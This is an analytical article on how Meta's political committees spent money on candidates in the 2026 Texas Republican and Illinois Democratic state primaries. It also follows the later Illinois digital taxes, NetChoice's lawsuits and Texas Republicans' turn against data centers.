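Meta has not explained why it spent two fifths of the money on Hancock, who was in third place in the comptroller race. A likely reason is that the comptroller administers the sales tax exemption that all three Meta campuses have. Hancock also met Meta's condition of backing incumbents or candidates for open seats, if an appointed incumbent counts.

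Meta may also have backed Hancock because he was Governor Abbott's candidate, and Abbott was likely to remember the help whether or not Hancock won. Abbott is a prominent supporter of the industry and has called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Lee reports that he received at least $1.6 million from technology executives in 2025, including $1 million from Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who sits on Tesla's board.

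Hancock's record on data centers was mostly administrative. During his first seven months in office, exemptions began for Meta's El Paso campus and for Temple Data Center, which Meta occupies. This is weak evidence that he favored Meta, because the law sets the conditions for the exemption and the office was approving dozens of data centers. But Meta knew how the office worked under Hancock and could not be sure a successor would run it the same way.

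Huffines was not an obvious threat to Meta either. He campaigned on ending rules that he thought burdened businesses and on cutting state agencies in the style of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Hancock's campaign also advertised his work on a Texas version of DOGE, so a technology company had little reason to prefer either candidate, at least on the size of government. The case for Hancock rested more on continuity and his ties to Abbott.

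The Texas Tribune reported that Abbott spent millions of dollars on Hancock in the last days of the campaign, so Meta's $495,000 was a small part of the outside help. The spending made little visible difference, though Hancock overtook Craddick, who had led him in both polls. Huffines received 1,191,151 votes and Hancock 490,933, while Craddick received 15.1 percent of the vote and Berlanga 3.9 percent.

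### Three open Senate seats

Texas has only 31 state senators, and those elected in 2026 were to serve four-year terms. A new senator would vote in the 2027 session, when the Legislature was expected to take up data centers, and again in 2029. This makes an open Senate seat worth more to a company than a House seat, and Meta spent about five to seven times as much on each Senate candidate as on the average House member.

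**District 3, East Texas.** Trent Ashby, a state representative from Lufkin, ran to succeed Robert Nichols, who was retiring. His opponent, Rhonda Ward, had never run for office but had served on a policy committee of the state Republican Party. Ward was more hardline than Ashby and had signed a pledge to support a referendum on Texas leaving the United States. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick endorsed neither candidate.

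James Moyer, a businessman, gave Ward's campaign nearly $2 million, about ten times what Meta spent to support Ashby and one of the largest donations to any Texas legislative candidate that season. Some residents feared that Moyer would have too much influence over Ward, particularly on the construction of AI data centers, although his company was not directly involved in any such project in the district. Ward told The Texas Tribune that the money came with "no strings attached".

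Suspicion about data centers fell mainly on Ward, even though Meta, which builds them, was paying for ads supporting her opponent. Voters could easily have missed this because Moyer's donation was a big story in the race, while Meta's smaller sum was spread over twelve candidates and arrived near the end.

Ashby's main work on technology had been on internet access. He wrote the 2021 law that created a state broadband office and a 2023 law that set up a fund to build networks. Both would appeal to Meta, which gains potential users whenever a rural area gets a better connection, but they are little evidence of how he would vote on AI or data centers. In a statement after his win, published in Bluebonnet News' *Ashby wins State Senate District 3 seat* (2026), he said he had run on protecting communities, growing the economy and defending conservative values. Of these, only the economy has an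 obvious connection to Meta's plans.

District 22 runs from the Fort Worth suburbs to Waco and includes Hood County, where commissioners twice voted down a moratorium on new data centers in February. The second vote, on 24 February, came in the week after Meta's first ads and a week before the primary. Brian Birdwell, the retiring senator, comes from Granbury, the county seat. The winner would represent both the residents who wanted the moratorium and the landowners and developers who did not, in a session likely to decide how much say counties have over new data centers.

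State Representative David Cook ran against Jon Gimble, the district clerk of McLennan County, and Rena Schroeder, a ranch director. Cook took two thirds of the vote and Schroeder less than 9 percent. Schroeder later announced that she would endorse the Democratic nominee, Amy Martinez-Salas, because she was concerned about support for AI data centers. This suggests that she considered Cook too friendly to the industry, although his votes and bills would be better evidence of his position.

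Cook had run for speaker in January 2025 as the candidate of the House's more rebellious Republicans, but lost to Dustin Burrows, who won with the support of most Democrats and some Republicans. Many Republican activists distrusted Burrows, and the party's executive committee had just adopted its resolution on data centers. Cook could also give Meta an ally with some credibility among the Republicans most likely to want restrictions. It was much less certain that he would use that credibility to help the industry, since the same activists could turn against him.

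In **District 4**, which covers areas north of Houston and toward the coast, Montgomery County District Attorney Brett Ligon ran for the seat Brandon Creighton had left to become chancellor of the Texas Tech University System. Ligon beat Charlie Miller by almost three to one. *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026), a post on the politics blog The Weaker Party, quotes the opening of a Houston Chronicle story that wrongly had Ligon running to replace Mayes Middleton. Middleton represented District 11, where Dennis Paul won the Republican nomination unopposed and without any reported help from Meta.

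Ligon had never served in the Legislature, so he had no votes on technology for Meta to judge. As a district attorney, he would have had few occasions to take a position on tax exemptions or water for data centers. Meta may have learned his views privately or through a questionnaire, or may have picked him because he was a strong favorite in an open race.

Because Creighton had left early, Ligon also had to win a special election on 2 May for the rest of the term. He defeated Ron Angeletti, a Democrat, with 75 percent of the vote and took office about eight months before the 2027 session. Because of the special election, Lee's April count listed Ligon separately from the ten other legislative candidates. He had already won his primary, though the separate listing could suggest otherwise.

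Elon Musk, who controls the social network X and the AI company xAI, also put money into Senate races. He gave $500,000 through a trust to the Texas Senate Leadership Fund, a committee Patrick had launched. According to Lee, the committee spent $50,000 on each of two Senate candidates and another $373,000 on ads, polling and other costs that it did not assign to particular races in its filing. Meta spent $152,000 on Ligon, the smallest of its three Senate sums but about three times what the committee spent directly on either of those candidates.

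Texas Republicans were hard to sort into friends and opponents of the industry. Patrick, for example, said he was "all in for AI and cryptos", but also that Texas could not be the "wild, wild West" and that data centers would have to supply their own power so that residents' electricity rates did not jump. Meta was already planning to pay for a gas plant beside its El Paso campus, so it could probably comply with such a rule, though smaller developers might have found it much harder.

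### Eight House members

All eight House candidates were incumbents. Only two Republican House members lost renomination in 2026, and Meta had backed neither of them. The $9,000 to $38,000 the committee spent in each district could pay for some mail and online ads but could hardly have dominated a race.

Hefner, Harris, Kerwin and Curry represent districts that Trump carried by 36 to 65 points in 2024, where the Republican primary usually decides who wins the seat. Lopez, Harris Davila, Hull and Meyer faced closer general elections, having won by 10 to 15 points in 2024. National Democrats put Lopez on their target list in January 2026 and added the other three in June. The four members in safe districts received about $133,000 from Meta and the four in competitive ones about $82,000. If Meta's main aim in February had been to protect Republican seats in November, it would probably have given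 more to the members in competitive districts.

Committee posts better explain some of the choices. In the 2025 session, Meyer chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax bills. A bill to reform or repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers would normally go there, and a chair can delay a bill or deny it a hearing. Harris chaired the Natural Resources Committee, which deals with water, the subject of many local complaints about data centers.

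Hefner and Hull also led committees, but theirs covered homeland security and human services, which have less to do with Meta's buildings. Meta may have backed them for their general influence. The speaker appoints committee chairs at the start of each session, so Meta was betting that these members would return and get similar posts.

Meta would have learned little from the members' votes on AI. When the Legislature passed the state's general AI law in 2025, all eight were in the House, as were Ashby and Cook, and Hancock was still in the Senate. Large majorities of both parties voted for the softened bill, and a legislator could have supported it while wanting strict rules, light rules or hardly any.

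Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that candidates usually notice who is spending on their behalf. He was talking about Congress, but the point also applies to these state House members. Even a chair who expects to win learns that Meta is willing to help, and showing this costs the company less than many new cars would.

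### Campaigning on taxes and schools

Nearly all of the money went through FP1 Strategies, a political consulting firm in Virginia, which provided digital advertising, mail and phone outreach to primary voters. Digital ads and mail can target likely Republican primary voters. Television in Dallas or Houston reaches millions of people who live outside a given district or will not vote, so it is a poor way to help a single House member.

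The first round of digital ads supported Hancock, Ashby and Ligon. The Hancock ad was about his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, and did not mention AI or data centers, according to the Houston Chronicle story quoted by The Weaker Party. The full ads for Ashby and Ligon were not yet available when the newspaper published its story.

These were sensible subjects for an ad about a comptroller. The office collects taxes and has great authority over the state's new school voucher program, which pays for private schooling or home schooling, according to The Texas Tribune's *primary election results 2026*. The subjects also matched Hancock's own message. *Proven Results Over Campaign Promises*, on the Kelly Hancock campaign's website, promised to keep taxes low and listed the launch of the voucher program among his achievements, along with border security and an end to diversity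 programs in state contracting. Meta's committee could not coordinate with the campaign, but it could use the themes on the public website.

The ad still omitted that Hancock's office administered a tax exemption worth many millions of dollars to Meta, which paid for the ad. A voter who heard that he kept taxes low would have thought of household taxes and had no reason to think of Meta's.

AI companies had good reason to avoid the subject, since an ad praising Hancock as a friend of the industry might well have helped Huffines. The Texas Tribune reported that polls showed most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. Senator Phil King, a Republican, said at a hearing in late March, "Everywhere we go, people are asking us about data centers."

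Other AI super PACs made the same choice in the congressional primaries. American Mission, part of the Leading the Future network, promoted Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". Its ad came closest to discussing AI when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The group's ad for another candidate, Jessica Steinmann, promised that she would advance American innovation. Both ads at least hinted at the sponsor's interests, but the description of the Hancock ad includes no such hint.

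The congressional groups were also spending more per candidate. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts AI-linked spending in Texas congressional races at $5.06 million for the whole year, including both groups that wanted light regulation and groups that wanted more. The groups spent about $748,000 of that on Gober, whose district has a small fraction of the state's voters. That was about 50% more than Meta spent on Hancock.

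The Texas Tribune wrote that the groups in the congressional races had "shrouded their connections to the industry" behind generic names and ads on other subjects. The criticism applies only partly to Meta, because its name is in its committee's Texas filings. The ad is easier to criticize, because a voter who knows that Meta paid for it may still not know what Meta wants from a comptroller.

Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a simpler explanation of what AI groups were doing in the congressional races: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits". On this view, the sponsor looks for candidates who already agree with it and helps them win on whatever issues voters like, so the ads don't have to persuade anybody about AI. This works well for the sponsor, but the winner cannot claim public support for the sponsor's policies because nobody asked voters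 about them.

Critics of the spending worried more about what would follow. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told Lee he thought the companies wanted to oppose any regulation because a rule is hard to reverse once it passes. Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with the Democrats, said sums like these could be very effective in legislative races, particularly in small media markets such as rural Texas, and could discourage officeholders from opposing the industry.

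Meta answered Lee by repeating its complaint about a "patchwork" of state AI rules and pointing to its earlier statement. That reply was about the purpose of the spending, and Meta did not explain the content of the ads. Waltens found that the company had also not said publicly what it wanted from the Texas Legislature. Republican primary voters therefore could not learn from the company, or from the one ad the Chronicle described, where Meta's candidates stood on data centers.

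## The four Democrats Meta backed in the Illinois primary

Meta did much worse in Illinois than in Texas. It backed four candidates in the Democratic primaries for the state House on 17 March 2026, and only Paul Kendrick, in the 12th District, won. Adam Braun and Aja Kearney lost races for open seats. Jaime Andrade, a member of the House since 2013, lost to Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, a labor organizer with about an eighth as much money behind him. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, a public radio review of outside spending in the primaries, called the results "a dismal showing" for Making Our Tomorrow, the committee Meta uses to back Democrats.

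### How much Meta spent

Meta gave the committee, Making Our Tomorrow, about $750,000 on 12 February, an amount IPM Newsroom reported as Meta's spending. Illinois State Board of Elections records show that the committee spent $561,032 of it between 18 February and 9 March, all paid to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions LLC, in 39 transactions. The committee reported a higher total to the IRS, $694,332 by 31 March. The difference of about $133,000 includes running costs and any ads in the last week before the vote, so the four candidates probably got between $561,000 and $694,000 worth of help.

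The committee received another $2 million by the end of March, according to the IRS report, but it had not yet spent all of the first $750,000. Meta had done much the same in Texas, where its Republican committee spent one payment on the primary and kept the next.

As in Texas, the committee's connection to Meta is easy to find in state records. They list Meta Platforms as the only donor and Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, as the committee's chair.

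Rich Miller, who writes the state politics newsletter Capitol Fax, counted $5.5 million in independent expenditures reported by 13 March for Illinois state races, including the one for comptroller (*Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races*, 2026). Two years earlier, outside groups had spent a little over $500,000 on all the state's legislative primaries. Meta's committee alone spent more than that in 2026, about a tenth of Miller's total.

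| Candidate | Meta, early count | Meta, by 13 March | Sports-betting committee, by 13 March | Democratic primary, 17 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick (12th District) | $142,000 | $230,000 | None reported | Won with 48 percent; nearest rival 23 percent |
| Adam Braun (13th) | $106,000 | $172,000 | $468,000 | Lost to Demi Palecek, who had 42 percent |
| Aja Kearney (34th) | $49,000 | About $85,000 (estimate) | $291,000 | Lost to Cleopatra Cowley, 41 to 59 percent |
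| Jaime Andrade (40th) | $43,000 | About $74,000 (estimate) | $364,000 | Lost to Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, 44 to 56 percent |

The early count, which totals $340,000, comes from the investment site Rallies. For the later count, Miller reports that Meta spent $172,000 on Braun and that Kendrick received $230,000 in independent expenditures, but does not explicitly say that Meta paid for all of the $230,000. It probably did, because Kendrick's share of Meta's money would then be 41 percent, close to the 42 percent in the early count. That leaves about $159,000 for Kearney and Andrade, which the table divides in the same proportion as in the early count.

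Meta spent an average of about $140,000 per House candidate in Illinois, compared with $27,000 for the eight Texas House members it backed. Kendrick got more than any of the Texas Senate candidates, though an Illinois House district has about 110,000 people and a Texas Senate district has around a million. The Texas House members were incumbents in little danger of losing, while all four Illinois candidates had serious opponents.

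### Why Meta chose these four

Meta's choices followed its rule of backing incumbents or entering open-seat races. The candidates' views on AI explain them less well. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*, an article on the fight over AI laws in Illinois, found that none of the four had led initiatives particularly friendly or unfriendly to AI companies. Advocates told Transformer that Meta cared less about each candidate's AI policy than about votes on broad proposals from Governor JB Pritzker, such as his pause in tax incentives for data centers and several social media measures.

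Rallies had the same explanation, but only one of the four, Andrade, was a lawmaker. His term ran until January 2027, and the winner of an open seat would normally not take office until then. Pritzker signed the new tax on social media platforms on 16 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media* (2026). Andrade was therefore the only one of Meta's candidates who could vote on it, and he had received the least in the early count.

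This suggests that Meta was mostly thinking about later sessions, when a new member could vote on AI rules, data centers or changes to the fee. A representative who stays for ten years, as many do in safe districts, would help the company much more than one vote in spring 2026.

Rallies also reported that several of the four had publicly supported stricter regulation of social media and data centers, but did not name them. This fits poorly with Meta's stated aim of backing candidates who embrace AI development. Meta may have thought their opponents would be worse, or that a moderate Democrat who favored some regulation would at least listen to the company. It might also have struggled to find anyone campaigning for lighter rules in a Chicago Democratic primary.

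### Positive ads and reluctant beneficiaries

Miller reported that Meta had pledged to keep its Illinois advertising positive, which fits its general practice of rewarding allies without attacking opponents. By 13 March, none of the other committees he tracked had attacked an incumbent, but some were running negative ads against challengers and candidates for open seats. Although campaigns often switch to positive mail in the final week, the sports-betting committee was still sending out attacks when he wrote.

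Miller also reported speculation that the spending was a test and that companies such as Meta might turn against incumbents in later elections. He did not predict that Meta would, but he pointed out that legislators hate having primary opponents and could come to fear them if a company or a billionaire might back one.

Meta's help had both benefits and drawbacks for the candidates, who could disown it but not refuse it. Transformer reported that opponents in the state races drew attention to the industry's spending and that some candidates, whom it did not name, publicly tried to distance themselves from tech money. A candidate could do this sincerely and still benefit from the ads.

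The four Democrats had good reason to worry about having to explain Meta's support in the last weeks of the primary. In a February poll of Illinois voters by Impact Research, 59 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation of major technology companies. Two groups that favor AI safety laws, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

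### Three open seats

**12th District.** Representative Margaret Croke gave up this Chicago seat to run for state comptroller. The Illinoize, a site that covers Illinois politics, reported on election night in *Legislative Primary Results* that Kendrick had worked in the Obama White House and on Pritzker's campaign staff. Meta therefore spent the most on a former employee of the governor whose fee would soon cost it money. Kendrick's work for Pritzker did not commit him to supporting the fee, but it gave little reason to expect him to oppose it.

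Kendrick faced Litcy Kurisinkal, Karim Lakhani and Mac LeBuhn. With about 90 percent of ballots counted, he led Kurisinkal, his nearest rival, 48 percent to 23. In the profile on his ActBlue donation page, he promised safe neighborhoods, growing small businesses, better transit, well-funded schools and protection from "Trump's attacks". The profile did not mention AI, social media or data centers.

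Schools seem to have caused much more argument in the race than technology. The week before the vote, Capitol Fax readers were still debating the school closures under former Mayor Rahm Emanuel in the comments on *Maybe don't do this* (2026). The education group Stand for Children had endorsed Kendrick in January, before Meta's first ads, so he had some establishment support without the company's help. His 25-point lead was too large to credit to $230,000 of advertising without better evidence. In November he was to face the Republican Justin Kumar, according to Ballotpedia's *Paul Kendrick*.

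The 13th District seat, also in Chicago, was open because Representative Hoan Huynh was running for Congress. Braun had lobbied for the sports-betting company DraftKings, according to Miller. Meta and the committee DraftKings funded spent a combined $640,000 on his race, including on attacks against James O'Brien, a well-funded rival.

Demi Palecek won with 42 percent, which The Illinoize called "a bit of a surprise". Palecek, a National Guard member, had said she would refuse orders if the Guard deployed in Illinois. O'Brien came second with 28 percent, so Braun finished third at best. The Illinoize called it a four-way race, but Planned Parenthood Action's *2026 Primary Voting Guide* (2026) lists five candidates, with Ridge Knapp and Sunjay Kumar as the other two.

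The attacks on O'Brien look like a mistake in hindsight. In a race with several candidates, voters who abandon the target of a negative ad do not necessarily switch to the candidate whose supporters paid for it. Some of O'Brien's voters may well have gone to Palecek, who was running against the influence of big donors.

Palecek also attacked Meta by name. Her campaign said in a press release that corporate committees and wealthy donors, including "MAGA billionaire" Mark Zuckerberg, were supporting Braun. It identified Making Our Tomorrow as a super PAC funded by Meta, and noted that Braun had registered as a lobbyist in January 2025 with Orrick, a law firm whose clients included DraftKings. Palecek said her campaign refused corporate PAC contributions. Braun's campaign did not immediately respond, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from Gambling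 Interests* (2026).

Braun had no legal way to stop Meta's ads, but the release was politically clever. A separate committee for Democrats could not hide Meta's Republican connections once Palecek's campaign had identified the committee as Meta's and linked it to Zuckerberg.

Her background made it easy to contrast her with Braun. Our Revolution, a progressive group that endorsed her ahead of the November election, says in *Demi Palecek for Illinois State House District 13* (2026) that she washed dishes as a teenager to help support her family and later joined the military to escape poverty.

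The **34th District** runs from the South Side of Chicago along the Indiana border to the Kankakee area. Representative Nick Smith did not seek re-election, and Kearney and Cleopatra Cowley competed for the open seat. Cowley began campaigning against gun violence after her daughter, Hadiya Pendleton, was shot and killed in 2013. Meta backed Kearney. Stand for Children supported Cowley, though it backed Kendrick and Andrade, as Meta did.

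Cowley beat Kearney by 18 points, although the two committees had spent roughly $376,000 supporting Kearney. More than three quarters of that money came from the sports-betting industry, and Meta's share was small. Voters had a simple choice between two candidates, and Cowley had a personal story that would have been hard to match with ads.

### The overlap with sports betting

American Future PAC, the sports-betting committee, had reported spending $2.6 million in ten state legislative contests by 13 March, more than four times Meta's total. DraftKings and FanDuel were its main backers in Illinois. A committee with the same name spent about $1.25 million on Democratic legislative primaries in Colorado, and The Colorado Sun (2026) traced that money to a federal super PAC funded by DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics.

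The betting companies were unhappy with Illinois's taxes. Cunningham-Cook's *Betting Against Increased Taxes, DraftKings Is Spending Big on Illinois State Races* reports that the state charges 25 cents on each bet and Chicago has added a 10.25 percent tax. It also reports that betting fell by 15 percent in a year after the state began charging by the bet. Meta was about to face a similar problem, since Pritzker's fee would charge it for each user. Both industries wanted legislators reluctant to raise such charges further.

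American Future backed three of Meta's four candidates and spent more on each of them than Meta did. The overlap does not show that the companies planned it together. Both were looking for business-friendly Democrats in winnable primaries, and the Chicago area had a limited number of them.

The sports-betting committee, American Future, won seven of its ten races. It lost the three in which it backed the same candidate as Meta, while Kendrick, the only Meta-backed candidate it did not support, won. This pattern may mean less than it appears to, because four of American Future's seven winners were incumbents, and another, Shantel Franklin, also had the endorsement of United Working Families, a left-wing Chicago organization that campaigned against the influence of billionaires. Corporate backing alone was clearly not enough to defeat a candidate, but it seems to have done more harm, or at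 least less good, where a strong opponent on the left could make an issue of it.

### Andrade's defeat in the 40th District

Andrade was the best placed of the four to help Meta. He had chaired the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and information technology in 2017 and in the 2019–2020 session, and he was still a member, according to Ballotpedia's *Jaime Andrade*. By 2026 he also sat on the public utilities committee and the revenue and finance committee, which could well consider bills on data centers' electricity use and on taxing technology companies. We can't tell from these posts how he would have voted, but a friendly member on any of these committees would have been useful to Meta.

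Andrade did not look especially vulnerable. He had won contested primaries by 19 points in 2016 and 30 points in 2020, and had no primary opponent in 2018, 2022 or 2024. Before entering the House, he had worked for more than a decade for Richard Mell, a powerful Chicago alderman. The Democratic Party of Illinois supported him again in 2026.

The left of the party contested the seat. Alvelo-Rivera was the executive director of the Latino Union of Chicago, which organizes day laborers and domestic workers. Cunningham-Cook described him as a democratic socialist running against an "entrenched Democratic machine incumbent". His supporters included the Chicago Teachers Union, Congresswoman Delia Ramirez and State Senator Graciela Guzmán, who could supply volunteers and credibility as well as money.

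Andrade had far more money behind him than his challenger, Alvelo-Rivera. Capitol Fax's *Money can't buy me love* (2026) reported that Andrade raised $1.1 million in 2026, on top of $214,000 he already had, and benefited from more than $840,000 in outside spending, for a total of more than $2.1 million. Alvelo-Rivera started the year with $31,000 and raised $237,000, for a total of $268,000.

Meta provided at most about 6 percent of all the money behind Andrade. By 13 March, American Future had spent $364,000 supporting Andrade and opposing Alvelo-Rivera, and the Common Ground Collective, a committee fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, had spent $346,000. The final total was about $840,000, so at most about $130,000 could have come from Meta, and the real figure was probably closer to the estimate of $74,000.

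The district also already had a lot of advertising. The busiest of Andrade's recent primaries, in 2016, drew 21,698 voters. At that turnout, the outside groups alone would have spent about $39 per voter, compared with the $2 or so per voter that Meta spent in the Texas Senate races. A few more positive ads could not have made much difference to voters already getting that much political mail.

Much of the other advertising was hostile. The Common Ground Collective attacked Alvelo-Rivera mainly for missing a couple of elections and for criticizing the Democratic Party. Andrade's campaign went further and sent mailers linking him to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. In one, the campaign said that some Washington politicians wanted to expand ICE in the community and that "Miguel Alvelo-Rivera is standing with them".

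Alvelo-Rivera did not favor expanding ICE. When the Chicago Tribune asked Andrade about the mailers, he supplied a document tracing a chain of connections that he said supported the claim, according to an excerpt in Miller's *Shenanigans!* (2026). The Tribune called the connection tenuous in its story, which ArcaMax also carried. The accusation was strange because Alvelo-Rivera ran an immigrant workers' organization, and many people in the city were angry about recent immigration raids. Capitol Fax found that Alvelo-Rivera had enough money to respond, and that part of his message was that Andrade was mischaracterizing things. The attack may have helped him by giving his supporters something concrete to be angry about.

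Asked about the primaries afterwards, Pritzker told Capitol Fax, "A whole bunch of money does not a good candidate make." He was not arguing that money is useless, since he had given $5 million to a committee supporting Juliana Stratton, his choice for the US Senate, who won.

### Whether Alvelo-Rivera campaigned against Meta

Alvelo-Rivera made corporate money an issue, but he and his closest allies did not single out Meta in their public statements. He told the Center for Media and Democracy that he would fight to tax wealthy corporations and individuals and "make sure they know our legislature isn't for sale". Cunningham-Cook's article for the center, published jointly with the magazine In These Times, was about DraftKings and did not mention Meta.

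33rd Ward Working Families, a neighborhood political group that supported him, called him the only candidate in the race "not taking money from corporations or billionaires" in its *2026 primary endorsements*. The claim was about the donations a campaign accepts, so it did not directly concern Meta's ads, though a voter who had seen them might not have cared about the difference.

United Working Families' *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) celebrated Alvelo-Rivera's victory and criticized AI companies for trying to weaken regulation. The AI committee it named was Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, which had spent about $2.5 million on two congressional candidates in Illinois. The statement also criticized Sacks's committee. Meta had spent much less and run positive ads, which probably made it a less tempting target.

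Palecek's campaign is therefore a much clearer case of a candidate using Meta's support against an opponent. In the 40th District, Meta's money was at most one example in a broader argument about who was funding Andrade's campaign, and Sacks and DraftKings were better known.

The result was still worse for Meta than losing an open seat. In a Ballotpedia survey completed before Meta's ads began, Alvelo-Rivera had called for public funding of elections and for corporations to "pay their fair share" in taxes. Andrade had won the district with 83.5 percent of the vote in the 2024 general election, so the Democratic primary winner was very likely to take the seat.

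## Illinois law and the Texas general election after the primaries

Illinois enacted the social media fee in June 2026, three months after three of Meta's four candidates there lost their primaries. The same law taxes targeted advertising, and that tax could cost Meta several times as much as the fee. In Texas, eleven of Meta's twelve candidates became Republican nominees, but the party lost the state House and the statewide offices in the general election.

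### The two Illinois taxes

The Illinois legislature passed SB 3019, a tax bill tied to the state budget, on 1 June, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 16 June. It keeps the fee tiers Pritzker proposed in February, which rise to 50 cents a month for each Illinois user above 1 million. The Secretary of State will collect the fee from January 2027, and the amounts will rise with consumer prices starting in 2028, according to the accounting firm EY's client alert *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026).

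A platform that doesn't pay the fee owes a monthly penalty equal to the unpaid fee plus any earlier penalties, so the debt doubles every month. If Meta has 8 million users in Illinois, its fee would be about $3.7 million a month, and one unpaid month would become a debt of about $29 million three months later. Meta would therefore have good reason to keep paying even while its trade association fought the fee in court.

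The advertising tax also starts in January 2027. It is 10 percent of what a company earns from targeted ads shown to people in Illinois, if the company earned more than $1 million from such ads in the previous twelve months. It covers ads that software places automatically using personal information about the viewer, specifically including ads on social media. Most of Meta's business is advertising of this kind. Ads on news organizations' own websites are exempt.

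If ads shown in Illinois bring in 1 percent of Meta's worldwide revenue, which was about $200 billion in 2025, the tax would cost the company $200 million a year, compared with about $44 million for the fee. The share could easily be higher, because Illinois has almost 4 percent of the US population and advertisers pay more to reach Americans than most other users.

The law does give Meta one protection by barring cities and counties with home rule (broad powers to set their own taxes) from taxing targeted advertising. Chicago therefore can't add its own ad tax to the state's, though the law leaves the city's existing tax on social media platforms in place.

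Bloomberg Government reported that SB 3019 should raise more than $800 million for a $55.9 billion budget. Cortright (2026) reports in *Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies* that officials expect about $200 million of that to come from the social media fee. The fee would be hard to repeal because the state would have to replace about a quarter of the new revenue.

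Jaime Andrade, the incumbent who lost his primary despite Meta's support, was still in the House when SB 3019 passed. It is unclear how he voted, but his vote would be a poor guide to his views on Meta. A Democrat who disliked the bill's fee could still have strong reasons to vote for it, because it also paid for much of the governor's budget and extended tax credits for research, affordable housing and theater productions.

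Legislators may still change the taxes. EY reported that they expected to settle more details before January and could also move the starting date. They had just passed a bill to delay a law restricting the fees merchants pay on card transactions by a year while a court case continued. Delaying the taxes would alienate fewer Democrats than repealing them, so a delay may be the most Meta can hope for from this legislature.

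### An incentive pause that needed no vote

The legislature considered Pritzker's pause in data center incentives during the budget talks but left it out of SB 3019. The governor then directed the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity to stop processing new incentive agreements from 1 July, according to PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026). Agreements the state had already signed remain valid.

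Meta's Illinois strategy looks weaker as a result. Advocates had told Transformer that Meta cared about votes on the governor's proposals, including the incentive pause, but Pritzker put the pause into effect without a vote. Meta's four candidates could not have voted it down even if they had all been in the House. However, a pause that depends on an instruction to a state agency is easier to lift than one written into law.

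### NetChoice goes to court

NetChoice, a technology trade association, led the opposition to both taxes. Its members include Meta and Google (Talamonti, 2026, *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee*). Meta lists NetChoice among its associations but notes that it does not agree with every position such groups take.

The day after the bill passed, Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, asked Pritzker to remove both taxes with an amendatory veto, which lets an Illinois governor send a bill back with changes. She called the provisions "constitutionally and legally defective" and predicted that litigation would cost far more than the taxes would raise. That prediction seems exaggerated, since the state expects $200 million a year from the fee alone. It makes more sense if she expected the courts to strike down the taxes and leave the state with little or no revenue.

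NetChoice sued in September over Illinois's taxes on targeted ads and social platforms. The group argues that the taxes violate the US Constitution and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms* (2026). Law360's *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media* describes two lawsuits in state court.

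The 1998 act bars states from taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce, such as a tax on something sold online but not on its offline equivalent. A tax that applies to Facebook ads but not to billboards is clearly open to challenge under the act. Illinois may have drafted its law to avoid this objection, because the definition covers ads delivered by "any other method" and names cable and satellite television. But few offline ads are placed automatically using personal data about the viewer, so most companies paying the tax would still be online.

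The constitutional objection concerns free speech. *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026), a commentary on the technology blog Techdirt, compares the fee with the tax Britain imposed on printed material in its American colonies in 1765. Two Supreme Court decisions are closer precedents. In 1936 the Court struck down a Louisiana tax on the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week, and in 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that only a few large newspapers had to pay. Like those taxes, the Illinois fee spares small publishers and falls mostly on a few very large ones.

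Illinois has a decent reply. In 1991 the Supreme Court let Arkansas charge sales tax on cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax was general and did not single out a small group of speakers. Illinois can also argue that its fee is a charge for collecting residents' data, since the amount depends on how many users a platform collects data from. Much will depend on whether the judges accept that description or see the fee as a tax on publishing.

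These cases can take a long time. Maryland has spent five years in court over a similar tax on digital advertising. *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (Reed, 2026) reports that Chicago's social media tax was also facing a lawsuit in June, when city officials said they were confident it was legal. EY pointed out that the city and state charges differ significantly, so a ruling on one might not settle the other.

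It is unclear whether a court has ruled in the Illinois suits since September. Both taxes will start on 1 January 2027 unless a court or the legislature intervenes. Winning the case against the advertising tax alone would probably be worth more to Meta than anything a few friendly legislators could achieve.

### Texas Republicans turn on data centers

Texas had more than 300 operating data centers by summer 2026 and at least 248 more planned. Most Texans opposed building them in their own communities, according to a June poll cited in *Sid Miller says Texas GOP will lose because of data centers* (Lozano Carver, 2026).

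Governor Greg Abbott, until then a prominent supporter of the industry, changed his position in June. He sent the Legislature recommendations for regulating data centers and called for an end to a major tax break for them, almost certainly the sales tax exemption that Meta's three campuses receive. Meta had backed Abbott's choice for comptroller in February, less than four months earlier, and may have hoped this would help it keep the governor's goodwill on taxes.

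In August, Abbott went further and paused approvals for data centers trying to connect to the state's grid until a statewide audit was complete. He told ABC that data centers had "dug their own grave" by failing to win over communities before starting their projects.

The pause probably did little direct harm to Meta. Its Fort Worth and Temple campuses were already open, and El Paso is connected to the western US grid rather than the main Texas one. Meta also planned to power the El Paso site from a gas plant next door. Companies looking for new sites in Texas had more reason to worry, and Meta could be one of them.

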